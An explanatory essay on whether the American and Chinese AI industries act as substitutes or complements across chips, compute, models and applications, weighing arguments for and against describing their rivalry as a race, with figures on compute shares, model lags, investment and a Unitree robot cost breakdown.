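# Do national AI industries compete or complement each other, and what follows for an AI race between great powers?

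## What it means for two countries' AI industries to compete or complement each other

The United States and China have the world's two leading artificial intelligence (AI) industries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research institute's collection of data and reports, puts both far ahead of every other country. Politicians often call the relation between the two a race, and so do some analysts. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, describes it as "fundamentally a two-country race". In Brookings' podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (June 23, 2026), the policy researchers Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman both rejected the description as too simple, though Edelman added that some people on each side do see a race and act on it.

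One industry's progress can hurt or help another. An airline loses when a rival on the same route improves, and gains when the company that builds its aircraft does. The word "race" assumes only the first kind of relationship, in which one side's progress lowers the other's chances. Whether Chinese progress in AI hurts Americans, or American progress hurts the Chinese, depends on what each side sells and to whom, and on whose gains one counts.

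### Substitutes and complements

Two products are substitutes when a gain in sales or quality for one reduces demand for the other. They are complements when an improvement in one raises the value of the other, or the demand for it. The economists Brandenburger and Nalebuff (2024), in *Symmetry and the Sixth Force*, state this in terms of a customer's willingness to pay, WTP, the most that the customer would give for a product. Products A and B are substitutes if

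WTP(A and B) ≤ WTP(A) + WTP(B)

and complements if the sign points the other way:

WTP(A and B) ≥ WTP(A) + WTP(B).

Where the two sides are equal, the products are independent, and the customer's interest in one has nothing to do with the other.

Suppose an American software firm wants a language model to answer its customers' emails. It would pay up to $6 million a year for a model from a US laboratory (a company that trains its own models, such as OpenAI) and up to $4 million for a somewhat weaker Chinese one. It would pay only $7 million for both, because it could send the hard emails to one and the easy emails to the other. That is less than the $10 million total of their separate values, so the two models are substitutes. Suppose also that the Chinese model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its trained parameters and run it. The model is worth nothing to the firm without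 computers to run it, and rented American AI computers are worth nothing to it without a model. Together they are worth $4 million, so the Chinese model and the American computers are complements.

Economists usually measure the same relation in market data with the cross-price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in sales of one product divided by the percentage change in the price of another. If Chinese models become 10% cheaper and US laboratories sell 2% less as a result, the elasticity is 0.2. A positive elasticity indicates that the products are substitutes, and a negative one indicates that they are complements.

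Companies that make complementary products can still compete over how to divide the profit. Brandenburger and Nalebuff's example is Microsoft and Intel from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s. A personal computer needed both an operating system and a processor, so each company's product made the other's more valuable, but Intel took roughly as much profit from each computer as Microsoft did. If many interchangeable firms had made the processors, Microsoft could have kept much more. A company therefore wants its complements to be good and cheap, and wants the firms that make them to have little market power. A Chinese open-weight model is close to ideal in this respect for an American cloud company (a firm that rents out computers in its data centres), because the company can offer the model to customers without bargaining with the developer each time.

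Brandenburger and Nalebuff show that a substitute can raise a rival's profits. A cheap generic drug can take the customers who care most about price, leaving the branded drug maker with loyal customers who will accept a large price increase. They consider this possible but unusual. Something similar could happen to US laboratories if cheap Chinese models took only the least demanding work, but it would be unwise to assume it will.

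The corresponding test for whole countries is whether country B gains, loses or is unaffected when country A's industry improves. An industry contains many products, so the overall effect on B is the sum of the effects from each, and B can gain from some and lose from others.

### How the answer changes from layer to layer

An AI product depends on several industries, together called the AI stack. At the bottom, firms design and manufacture chips. Data centres house the chips and supply them with electricity. Developers use the chips' computing power, or compute, to train and run models, and application firms build the models into products such as coding tools or factory software. Epoch AI notes that the two countries compete across the whole stack, down to chip manufacturing.

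The relative strength of America and China differs by layer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay with figures from 2025, divides the stack into compute, models and applications. It estimates that America has about ten times China's compute and a lead in models that comes mostly from that compute, but it identifies applications as the layer where China is most likely to dominate, because of its strength in advanced manufacturing. These are judgments about who is ahead, and to learn who gains or loses from an improvement at one layer, one has to trace its effects on the others.

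Suppose Chinese developers release a better open-weight model. US laboratories, which sit at the same layer, lose some customers. US cloud companies rent out more computers to run the new model, and their chip suppliers may sell more chips. American application firms get a cheaper input, but those with Chinese competitors may keep little of the benefit because their competitors get it too. Or suppose Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, improves them. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, loses any sales in China that it might have made under US export controls. Chinese laboratories can then train better models, so American users of those models gain from the better Chinese chips.

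Firms at the same layer usually sell substitutes, and firms at neighbouring layers usually sell complements. This pattern is weakest for research. Astral Codex Ten observes that each country quickly picks up or steals most of the other's advances in training methods, so a laboratory can learn from the same rival that takes its customers.

The invented software firm has been paying a US laboratory $5 million a year. It moves all of that work to the Chinese open-weight model, which a US cloud company serves at a tenth of the price. The table shows how much each party gains or loses per year, both in this case and if the firm had instead bought access from the Chinese developer's own service at the same price. All the figures are invented.

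| Party | A US cloud company runs the model | The Chinese developer runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory (revenue) | −$5.0 million | −$5.0 million |
| US cloud company (revenue) | +$0.5 million | 0 |
| US application firm (savings) | +$4.5 million | +$4.5 million |
| Chinese developer (revenue) | 0 | +$0.5 million |
| The three US firms together | 0 | −$0.5 million |

In the case with the American cloud, a Chinese product has displaced an American one, but no money has left the United States. The Chinese developer may receive nothing unless its licence requires a fee or the cloud company has agreed to share revenue.

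The laboratory loses less profit than revenue, because it no longer pays for the computing needed to run the firm's emails through its own model. It may have rented that computing from the same cloud company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. If $2 million of the original $5 million went on such rent, the laboratory is only $3 million worse off. The cloud company loses that $2 million and gains $0.5 million, which leaves it $1.5 million worse off. The three American firms' gains and losses still sum to zero, as in the bottom row, because so far money has only moved between them.

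Any real gain to the United States comes from later effects. The cheaper model may need fewer chips and less electricity, which frees them for other work, and the application firm may use its savings to expand. The United States may also suffer a real loss if the laboratory would have spent its lost profit on research that benefited other Americans. Much of the disagreement about Chinese open-weight models is about the relative size of these later effects, which cannot be determined from the first-round gains and losses.

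The example is invented, but companies do make this kind of switch. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Airbnb relies on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, for its customer service. According to Epoch AI, the largest American clouds all host open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Brookings episode, Edelman said American companies tell him privately that they are uncomfortable running Chinese open models but do it anyway because the models cost 5% of what US ones do. This is an anecdote from one well-placed person, and measuring how much American business has switched requires usage and spending data.

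### Companies, governments and economies

"China gains" can mean that Chinese AI companies earn more, that the Chinese government comes closer to its aims, or that people in China are better off overall. The same goes for "the US". In the table, the American laboratory loses while the American economy roughly breaks even. The table has no row for the US government, which may care about tax revenue, jobs, and whether American software depends on a Chinese supplier.

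Statistics often blur the difference between a country and its companies. Epoch AI's count of AI chips belonging to "China" covers chips that it infers went to companies based in the People's Republic, and it warns that this does not mean the government owns them. Companies also build data centres abroad, so counting by owner gives different results from counting by location. The companies can have foreign owners too. CSIS cites a figure from the U.S.-China Commission, which advises Congress, of 286 Chinese companies listed on US stock exchanges. An American pension fund that holds Alibaba shares gains a little when Alibaba's Qwen models earn money.

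Interests can therefore diverge inside a single country. Nvidia profits from selling chips to Chinese laboratories, but the US government restricts those sales. American application firms want the cheapest adequate model, while American laboratories don't want to compete with cheap models. Chinese progress may therefore reduce an American laboratory's revenue without reducing US national income. Whether it also harms the US government's interests may be impossible to judge until someone specifies the government's goals.

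### When one side's effort provokes the other's

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), a working paper that became a journal article in 1985, introduced the terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes". They sound like ordinary complements and substitutes but describe how competitors react to each other. Two firms' moves are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one (a lower price or a larger output) raises what the other would earn from becoming slightly more aggressive, which leads it to do so. They are strategic substitutes if more aggressive play by one lowers that return, which leads the other to become less aggressive. Two petrol stations in a price war sell substitutes, but their price cuts are strategic complements because a cut by one increases the other's return from cutting its own price.

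The idea carries over by analogy to governments. Let *a* and *b* be the efforts that countries A and B put into AI, and suppose that A's welfare is

V = a + k·a·b + g·b − a²/2.

The last term is the cost of A's effort. *g* measures the direct good or harm that B's effort does to A, and *k* measures how far B's effort makes A's own effort more worthwhile. A does best by choosing a = 1 + k·b. If B faces the same situation and *k* is 0.5, both countries settle at an effort of 2, whereas each would have stopped at 1 if *k* were zero. This escalation can happen whether or not the countries' interests conflict. One more unit of effort by B changes A's welfare by k·a + g, which here equals 1 + g. A therefore loses one unit of welfare if *g* is −2 and gains two if *g* is +1, even though both countries spend the same amount in either case.

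If two governments raise their AI budgets in step, an observer can conclude that each is responding to the other, but not that either is harmed by the other's progress. For example, Chinese open-weight models might save American firms a great deal of money even as every new release prompts the US government to spend more.

One country's effort in AI may provoke more effort from its rival. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper that maps national AI power as a diagram of causes and effects, describes a loop in which the threat from an adversary prompts a state to expand its electricity, water and computing infrastructure, and the adversary may respond by trying to hold that expansion back. In the paper, the arms race depends on governments treating relative AI power as a focus of their decisions. The model is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how strong the effect is. Standard models of investment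 between competing firms often predict the opposite. A firm whose rival has cut its costs sells less, so it has less to gain from cutting its own and falls further behind. Governments may not behave like firms here, particularly where they see a security threat, but escalation has to be shown case by case.

### Where the two industries stand in late 2026

The United States has far more computing power than China, though China's share depends on whether one counts the chips located there, the chips Chinese companies own, or the chips they can use. Epoch AI estimated on October 27, 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. It also estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates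 that Chinese firms have access to about an eighth of the world's compute, including smuggled chips and the foreign computers they rent over the internet. Its central estimate is the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as the common unit), with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China illegally through 2025.

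Epoch AI measured the performance of large computing clusters in May 2025 and found that the United States had three-quarters of the total and China had 15%. These older figures still circulate, but the difference between that 15% and the newer 10% is not evidence of a Chinese decline, because the methods differ. The revenue gap is also wide. Epoch AI estimated on October 6, 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

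The gap in model quality is smaller and less certain. Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026) is a March commentary by Luo Zhiheng, chief economist of the Chinese brokerage Yuekai Securities. An AI-generated digest published with it puts the American lead in frontier models, the most capable at a given date, at roughly seven months, without explaining how the lead was measured. Edelman said in June that the lead might be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asks. These are not two independent measurements, and seven months is best treated as a plausible middle value. Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights and American ones mostly do not, so the lag of Chinese models is probably close to the lag of open-weight models.

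The lag determines which American products a Chinese model can replace. A Chinese model that is seven months behind can substitute for American models on any work the best of them could do seven months ago, but it is a poor substitute for customers who need the newest capabilities.

The American and Chinese governments have declared different aims. CSIS describes an American strategy that ties economic growth to frontier AI, with private capital paying for very large data centres and regulation shaped around their construction. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan describes an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance arriving together. China's "AI Plus" policy focuses on putting AI to use. CSIS identifies three parts to the Chinese approach: investment in core industries, dependable open-source platforms, and the integration of AI across the economy. The reasoning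 is that models fitted to particular commercial needs will pay off sooner than frontier models, and that low prices will win customers in developing countries. On the Brookings podcast, Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do any cognitive task that a person can.

Declared aims are an imperfect guide to results. A Microsoft estimate of November 2025, which CSIS cites, puts AI use at 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese. This counts against the view that China leads in using AI, although it still has many more working-age users. The two countries' aims may also be converging. According to the digest of Luo's commentary in Caixin, China is seeking pathways to AGI under its new five-year plan, while the United States is working to catch up in real-world applications. The more their strategies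 converge, the more often American and Chinese firms will operate at the same layer of the stack, where their products are most likely to be substitutes.

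## The view that the two industries are in one race

A person can accept that American cloud companies profit from Chinese models and still call the contest a race. On this view, what the leading country could do with its lead matters much more than the money firms win from one another. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), titled "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026).

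Such statements rest on three arguments. The first is that AI could speed up AI research and so turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The second is that the country whose chips, cloud services and models the world adopts will collect income and influence for years. The third is that commercial progress in AI is also military progress. Politicians and laboratory heads often treat these arguments as one, but each depends on its own premise, so evidence against one may not weaken the other two.

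### A lead that grows until it is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to permit "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out what a person has to believe for this possibility to justify racing. The person must believe that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not would confer the decisive advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or likely to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing, but they present the case for it fairly. A decisive strategic advantage would also give the competition a finish. They observe that a race needs one, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race.

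According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration's export controls came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, states the argument vividly. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly. It would end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Billions of automated scientists could then make a century of military progress in less than a decade. As a historical comparison, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more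 than 3,000.

If research runs ten times faster than normal, making a century's progress in a decade, each year of lead equals about ten ordinary years. A lead of two or three years would then match the 20 or 30 that the coalition had. The seven months by which Chinese models may trail today would equal about six years. For seven months to equal 25 years, research would have to run more than 40 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if there was a rapid intelligence explosion. These estimates also ignore the time it takes to build weapons once they are designed, which he expected robot factories to shorten.

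Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates two degrees of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" might come from a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure but leave its nuclear forces able to retaliate. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, for instance by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or by stopping the missiles that survived a first strike. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably deliver one. Neither work demonstrates that it would. Both list technologies that might, and it is hard to give stronger evidence about weapons that don't exist.

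Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made a more cautious version of the argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would need millions of chips. If China could not get those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems. He was unsure their lead would last, but because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If China did get the chips, he feared it would pull ahead, because it has a large industrial base and could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses.

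Amodei's two worlds have turned out to be hard to tell apart. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese firms together already have access to the equivalent of millions of advanced chips, though no single laboratory has them all. Amodei's company, Anthropic, now puts more weight on the ratio of the two countries' compute. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) explains how a compute advantage compounds. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so finds more improvements to its training methods, which let it get more out of each chip. As models take over more of the research, the same compute advantage produces still more improvements. If this is right, Chinese laboratories will fall further behind. Anthropic thinks closing the gaps in export controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months.

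### Whether followers stay close

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, answered the Action Plan in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He accepts that the two countries are rivals but doubts that either will win outright. They compete over frontier models, over computing infrastructure, over whose technology and standards other countries use, and over putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in another. He thinks the difference between the best American and Chinese models is already marginal for drafting text, routine coding or customer service. He finds "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" the most plausible outcome, with American firms keeping the most advanced services while Chinese firms gain ground with cheaper models and with AI in machines. In 2025, Kahl and Mitre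 had already counted at least five distinct races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questions the word "race" for a different reason. In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* he quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who notes that Chinese laboratories are behind, "but not by years". Wang would expect them to follow closely if an American laboratory built superintelligence. He doubts that the United States would keep its monopoly unless the advantage were decisive at once, since it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that getting the bomb first mattered in the Second World War, but that coming second, third or fourth seems to have mattered less in the Cold War. How much it matters to be second in AI would then depend on whether AI eclipses nuclear weapons and whether the United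 States and China are already fighting for survival.

Kahl's list of separate contests doesn't by itself defeat the argument, because Aschenbrenner claimed that superintelligence would redesign the robots, factories and weapons, so a country ahead in models would soon be ahead in the rest. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics should count for so little in that process. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly a lead in models would become military power. A country seven months behind can respond if that takes years, but probably can't if it takes weeks.

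Believers in the race can answer that automated research is shortening the time. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Fist and Khan are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but say it is less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities.

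That uncertainty matters because the argument depends on a very large acceleration. AI can write most of the code without making research 40 times faster, since someone still has to choose the experiments and wait for the chips to run them. Amodei's report carries some weight because he can see inside a leading laboratory, but his company also competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips he wants to restrict. Followers can use automation too, and observers don't yet agree on whether a runaway lead has begun. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, a discussion from the summer of 2026, Sebastian Mallaby said that China had just announced a string of models that competed with Western ones in capability. In September, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described China as too far behind for an American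 slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

### Customers who build on one country's technology

An American lead could be valuable even without an intelligence explosion. If governments and companies abroad build on one country's chips, clouds and models, that country earns money from them for years and its technical standards become the norm. It can also threaten to stop supplying them. In the White House's announcement of the Action Plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that policy should ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology". *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Katten, lists among the plan's key policies an export programme in which the Commerce and State Departments work with industry. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had used the same reasoning two months before the announcement. According to *The Real AI Race*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article,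 he cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

China could win this contest with weaker models. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centres are common around the world, especially in poorer countries, and offer second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. The data centres run on older chips, which China can spare for export because its own developers use American chips that they have bought under licence, smuggled in or rented remotely. The Chinese government gains influence over the countries that depend on these data centres, even though American laboratories still have the best models.

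The argument depends on customers finding it hard to switch suppliers, so it is more convincing for chips and cloud services than for models, which get most of the attention. A company can fairly easily replace an open-weight model it has downloaded, and the developer can't take the model back. A country that has filled data centres with Huawei chips and trained its engineers to use them would lose far more by switching.

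It also describes a contest with no end. Market shares change, and each country can hold a large share in different regions for decades. Anthropic itself objects to the word "race" because it can suggest a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage.

### Commercial progress as military potential

The software that answers a company's emails is closely related to software that armed forces want. Countries have turned industrial strength into military strength before. According to Foreign Affairs (2023), European states used the economic power of the Industrial Revolution to occupy or control more than 80% of the world's land by 1914, and at the height of the Second World War Allied factories produced over 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as Axis factories.

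Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys AI from commercial developers, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It believes a government could deploy a new AI capability of this kind within weeks. Its main example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before any American developer had a comparable one. Deployment within weeks is believable for cyberattacks, which need only software, but much less so for drone swarms, which also need drones and people who know how to use them.

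This argument holds only if civilian AI becomes military capability fairly directly and a state's safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the second condition with the familiar argument that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each tries to preserve its relative power. If trade in AI made the United States 10% richer and China 20% richer, both would be better off, but China's resources would grow by about 9% relative to America's.

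Chinese advances in AI could worry an American general even if AI research never accelerated and no foreign customers were locked in, because they would make the Chinese military stronger. That would be true even if the two industries were perfect complements, with every Chinese advance adding to American profits. But electricity and steel also add to military strength, and few people would describe every Chinese power station as a loss for the United States. How much weight the argument deserves depends on how much more directly AI adds to military strength than they do, and this probably varies a lot between, say, a tool for finding software flaws and a customer-service chatbot.

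The three arguments can lead to opposite policies. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. According to Kahl, the reasoning was that the sales would earn revenue and strengthen American technical standards without risking the American edge in innovation. This applies the argument about customers to the rival itself. Anyone who expects compute to compound into a decisive lead, or who worries mainly about the Chinese military, should want to block the sale. Anthropic's position follows from those two worries. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

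### What a lead is for

People who agree that the United States must stay ahead disagree about what it should do with the lead. Trump wants dominance and has rejected calls to slow down. In 2025, Amodei wrote that he wanted to stop authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, but that they should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine. By September 2026, he wanted to use some of the lead to allow more time for safety research, because he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek whatever agreements they can verify with authoritarian states.

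Amodei holds that a slowdown in AI development must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He therefore combines it with chip restrictions, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Aschenbrenner had made a similar connection in 2024. He wanted a lead large enough to give up part of it for safety, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead would still be well ahead after such a delay, but one two months ahead would end up four months behind. Today's seven-month lead would shrink to one month. Aschenbrenner considered an early treaty fanciful, because a state that cheated might gain the decisive advantage. Once it was clear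 that the United States would win, however, he would have offered China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

Most safety measures would set a country back by far less than six months. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. The conflict between safety and staying ahead is serious mainly for long pauses. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Such coordination would ease the conflict because the rival would slow down too.

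Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger of a strategic monopoly as seriously as Aschenbrenner does and conclude that no state should try for one. A rival that expects to lose everything has strong reasons to interfere before that happens, by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or bombing a data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They want the United States to compete by making its own chips and adopting AI in its economy and armed forces. Aschenbrenner also saw the danger of a last-ditch attack, and meant his offer to China partly to prevent one. But he would make the offer only when an American victory was already clear, and by then China might have decided to strike.

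## The view that the two industries divide the work

Many analysts think the United States and China are trying to do different things in AI, contrary to what the arguments for a race assume. In their view, American companies concentrate on frontier models, advanced chips and cloud services, while Chinese companies concentrate on cheap open-weight models, robots and the use of AI in factories. If each country makes what the other lacks, progress in one may help the other.

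The contrast predates today's chatbots. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee argued that most of the great inventions in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had already been made. Success would now go to whoever applied them, he thought, and China had plenty of engineers, data and aggressive start-ups. He was predicting who would come out ahead, not that both countries would benefit. Much also remained to be invented, since the large language models over which the two countries now compete mostly came after his book.

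### Two bets

In JPMorganChase's view, the United States is betting that a country wins at AI by having the most capable models, while China is betting on wide adoption and on building AI into physical systems.

Spending fits this description. According to the consulting firm BCG (2026), capital investment by the top technology companies in 2025 was more than $400 billion in the United States and $63 billion in China. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, a newsletter summary of Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment that year at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though it warns that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. Chinese developers also charge less. BCG's figures for May 2026 put the price of China's top model at $1.71 per million tokens (a token is a short word or part of one) and that of America's at $11.25.

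China's specialisation is clearest in robots. CSIS counts 2,027,200 robots at work in Chinese factories in 2024 and 393,700 in American ones. But China has far more factory workers, and BCG puts its robots per worker at half the American level. A factory robot also does not necessarily use AI. The evidence that Chinese organisations lead in using AI more generally is weak, because the surveys CSIS compares contradict each other. One from July 2024 found that 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones were using generative AI. Another, from March 2025, found 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America.

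CSIS nevertheless calls the two industries "complementary stacks" because American firms use Chinese models and Chinese firms use American stock exchanges. It asks whether either country can finish without the other's capabilities. JPMorganChase starts from much the same pair of bets and still sees one race, so describing who does what doesn't settle whether the industries compete or complement each other.

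Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, gives a more worried version of this view in *The Bitter Lessons*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. AI researchers use "the bitter lesson" to mean the repeated finding that more computing power beats clever hand-made design. Ball thinks the American economy has become a heavily leveraged bet on this lesson, mainly through the decisions of private companies. He sees China's approach as combining AI in physical devices, open models that follow closely behind the American ones, and adoption in businesses now. Each strategy suits its country. By most accounts, he writes, American self-driving cars are better drivers, but Chinese firms make cars that are better to ride in. He thinks robots may go the same way, with smarter American ones and sturdier Chinese ones. If so, a customer might well want a Chinese robot that runs American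 software.

Yet Ball calls it a "sad reality" that the strategies are complementary. He regrets that the two countries missed a chance to grow richer by each pursuing its strengths, and he believes they are now locked into a structural conflict. His account of manufacturing helps explain his reservations. American firms once outsourced basic production to China, and China used that foundation to make more advanced and more strategic goods. He now thinks the United States is probably behind in many important areas of robotics. He wants it to rebuild its manufacturing, and would put robotics near the top of the list for investment from trade deals, with data centres near the bottom.

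Ball says little about why structural conflict should rule out the gains he describes. A reader who replied to the post argued that this step depends on questionable assumptions about where AI is leading and that there should be more room for collaboration. Ball also describes a good deal of ordinary rivalry between the two industries. He says Chinese open models erode the profit margins of American AI firms, as a substitute would.

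Adriana Hoyos is much more optimistic in *The US-China AI Race Has One Winner*, where she calls American AI the brain of an intelligent system and Chinese AI its nervous system. She advises companies to ask "which layer of our stack needs which ecosystem?" rather than which country's AI to use. Her examples include Tesla, which has more than half of its production capacity in Shanghai and works closely with the Chinese battery maker CATL, and Apple, which has spent decades building products with Chinese partners.

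These examples show that American companies profit from Chinese manufacturing, as they did before the AI boom, but they are weaker evidence about AI. BCG reports that Apple works with Alibaba inside China and with OpenAI everywhere else. Neither partner can serve both markets, so Apple has to maintain two versions of its product. Its use of both countries' AI is therefore better evidence of separation than of a shared system.

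### Specialisation, complementarity and mutual gain

People who describe a division of labour usually make three claims: that each country specialises in a different layer, that each country's product makes the other's more valuable, and that both countries gain. There is plenty of evidence that the countries specialise, but specialisation alone does not show that the other two claims are true.

Countries can specialise and still sell substitutes. One country might build trains and another aircraft, and both would compete for the same travellers. In AI, a factory that wants to inspect its products could pay for an American frontier model that does the job with little preparation, or take a cheap Chinese model and hire engineers to build software around it. Each country would be doing what it does best, but a better American model would reduce demand for the Chinese approach. Ball similarly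 warns that companies can waste time building software around today's models, only to find that the next generation works without it.

Specialised industries can also be almost unconnected. If China kept out American models and the United States kept out Chinese robots, each could keep specialising, and progress in one country would have little direct effect on the other.

Complementarity doesn't guarantee that both sides gain. Suppose a chip and a robot body are worthless separately, but a customer will pay $10,000 for the two together. The chip costs $3,000 to make and the body $5,000, leaving $2,000 to share. If only one company can make the chip and dozens can make the body, the chip company can charge $5,000. The robot maker then spends $10,000 to earn $10,000, so the whole gain goes to the country that makes the chip.

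Dividing the work between countries can be profitable at first and harmful later. JPMorganChase describes how American chip companies began moving fabrication abroad in the 1990s to concentrate on design, where margins were highest. The companies earned enormous returns, but the country became dependent on foreign factories, and the US government has since used tax breaks, grants and trade policy to bring production back. Whether the United States gained overall depends on how harmful one thinks that dependence is.

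### A chip, a model and a robot

Unitree, a Hangzhou company, makes humanoid and four-legged robots. It shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, the most of any company according to the prospectus cited in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). One of its robots can combine an American chip, a Chinese open-weight model and a Chinese body.

Imports make up roughly 20% of Unitree's purchases, according to its prospectus, which doesn't specify what they are. The research firm Kharon found that one of Unitree's main suppliers provides "international-brand" computing modules, and that the only such brand in the supplier's related online listings is Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots. In June 2026, Nvidia also announced a robot design for researchers that combines Unitree hardware with its Jetson Thor computer and mechanical hands from a Singapore-based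 company (MEXC, 2026). Nvidia sells one Thor model from $2,999 each in orders of 1,000, and TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available* lists another at $1,999.

The robot then needs a model to turn what its cameras see into movements. Unitree's *UnifoLM-VLA-0* starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that handles images and text. Unitree trained it further on robotic and general data, including about 340 hours of recordings from real robots. Unitree says the resulting model can carry out 12 kinds of task on its G1 humanoid. These were experiments, so the robots it sells may run something else. Alibaba gives the original model away and presumably earned nothing from this use. Unitree also lets others download its version for free, but only for noncommercial use.

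Unitree builds the robot's body and many of its main components, including the motors, gear reducers and hands. Cheng's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* gives an average humanoid price of about $24,300 for the first nine months of 2025. Unitree's gross margin on humanoids, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 62.9%. The table applies these averages to a robot with the cheaper Thor module. It is illustrative because Unitree doesn't publish the costs of a single robot.

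| Who receives the money | Amount | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, for the computing module | $2,000 | 8% |
| Alibaba, for the original model | $0 | 0% |
| Other suppliers, labour and production costs | $7,000 | 29% |
| Unitree, as gross profit | $15,300 | 63% |
| Total | $24,300 | 100% |

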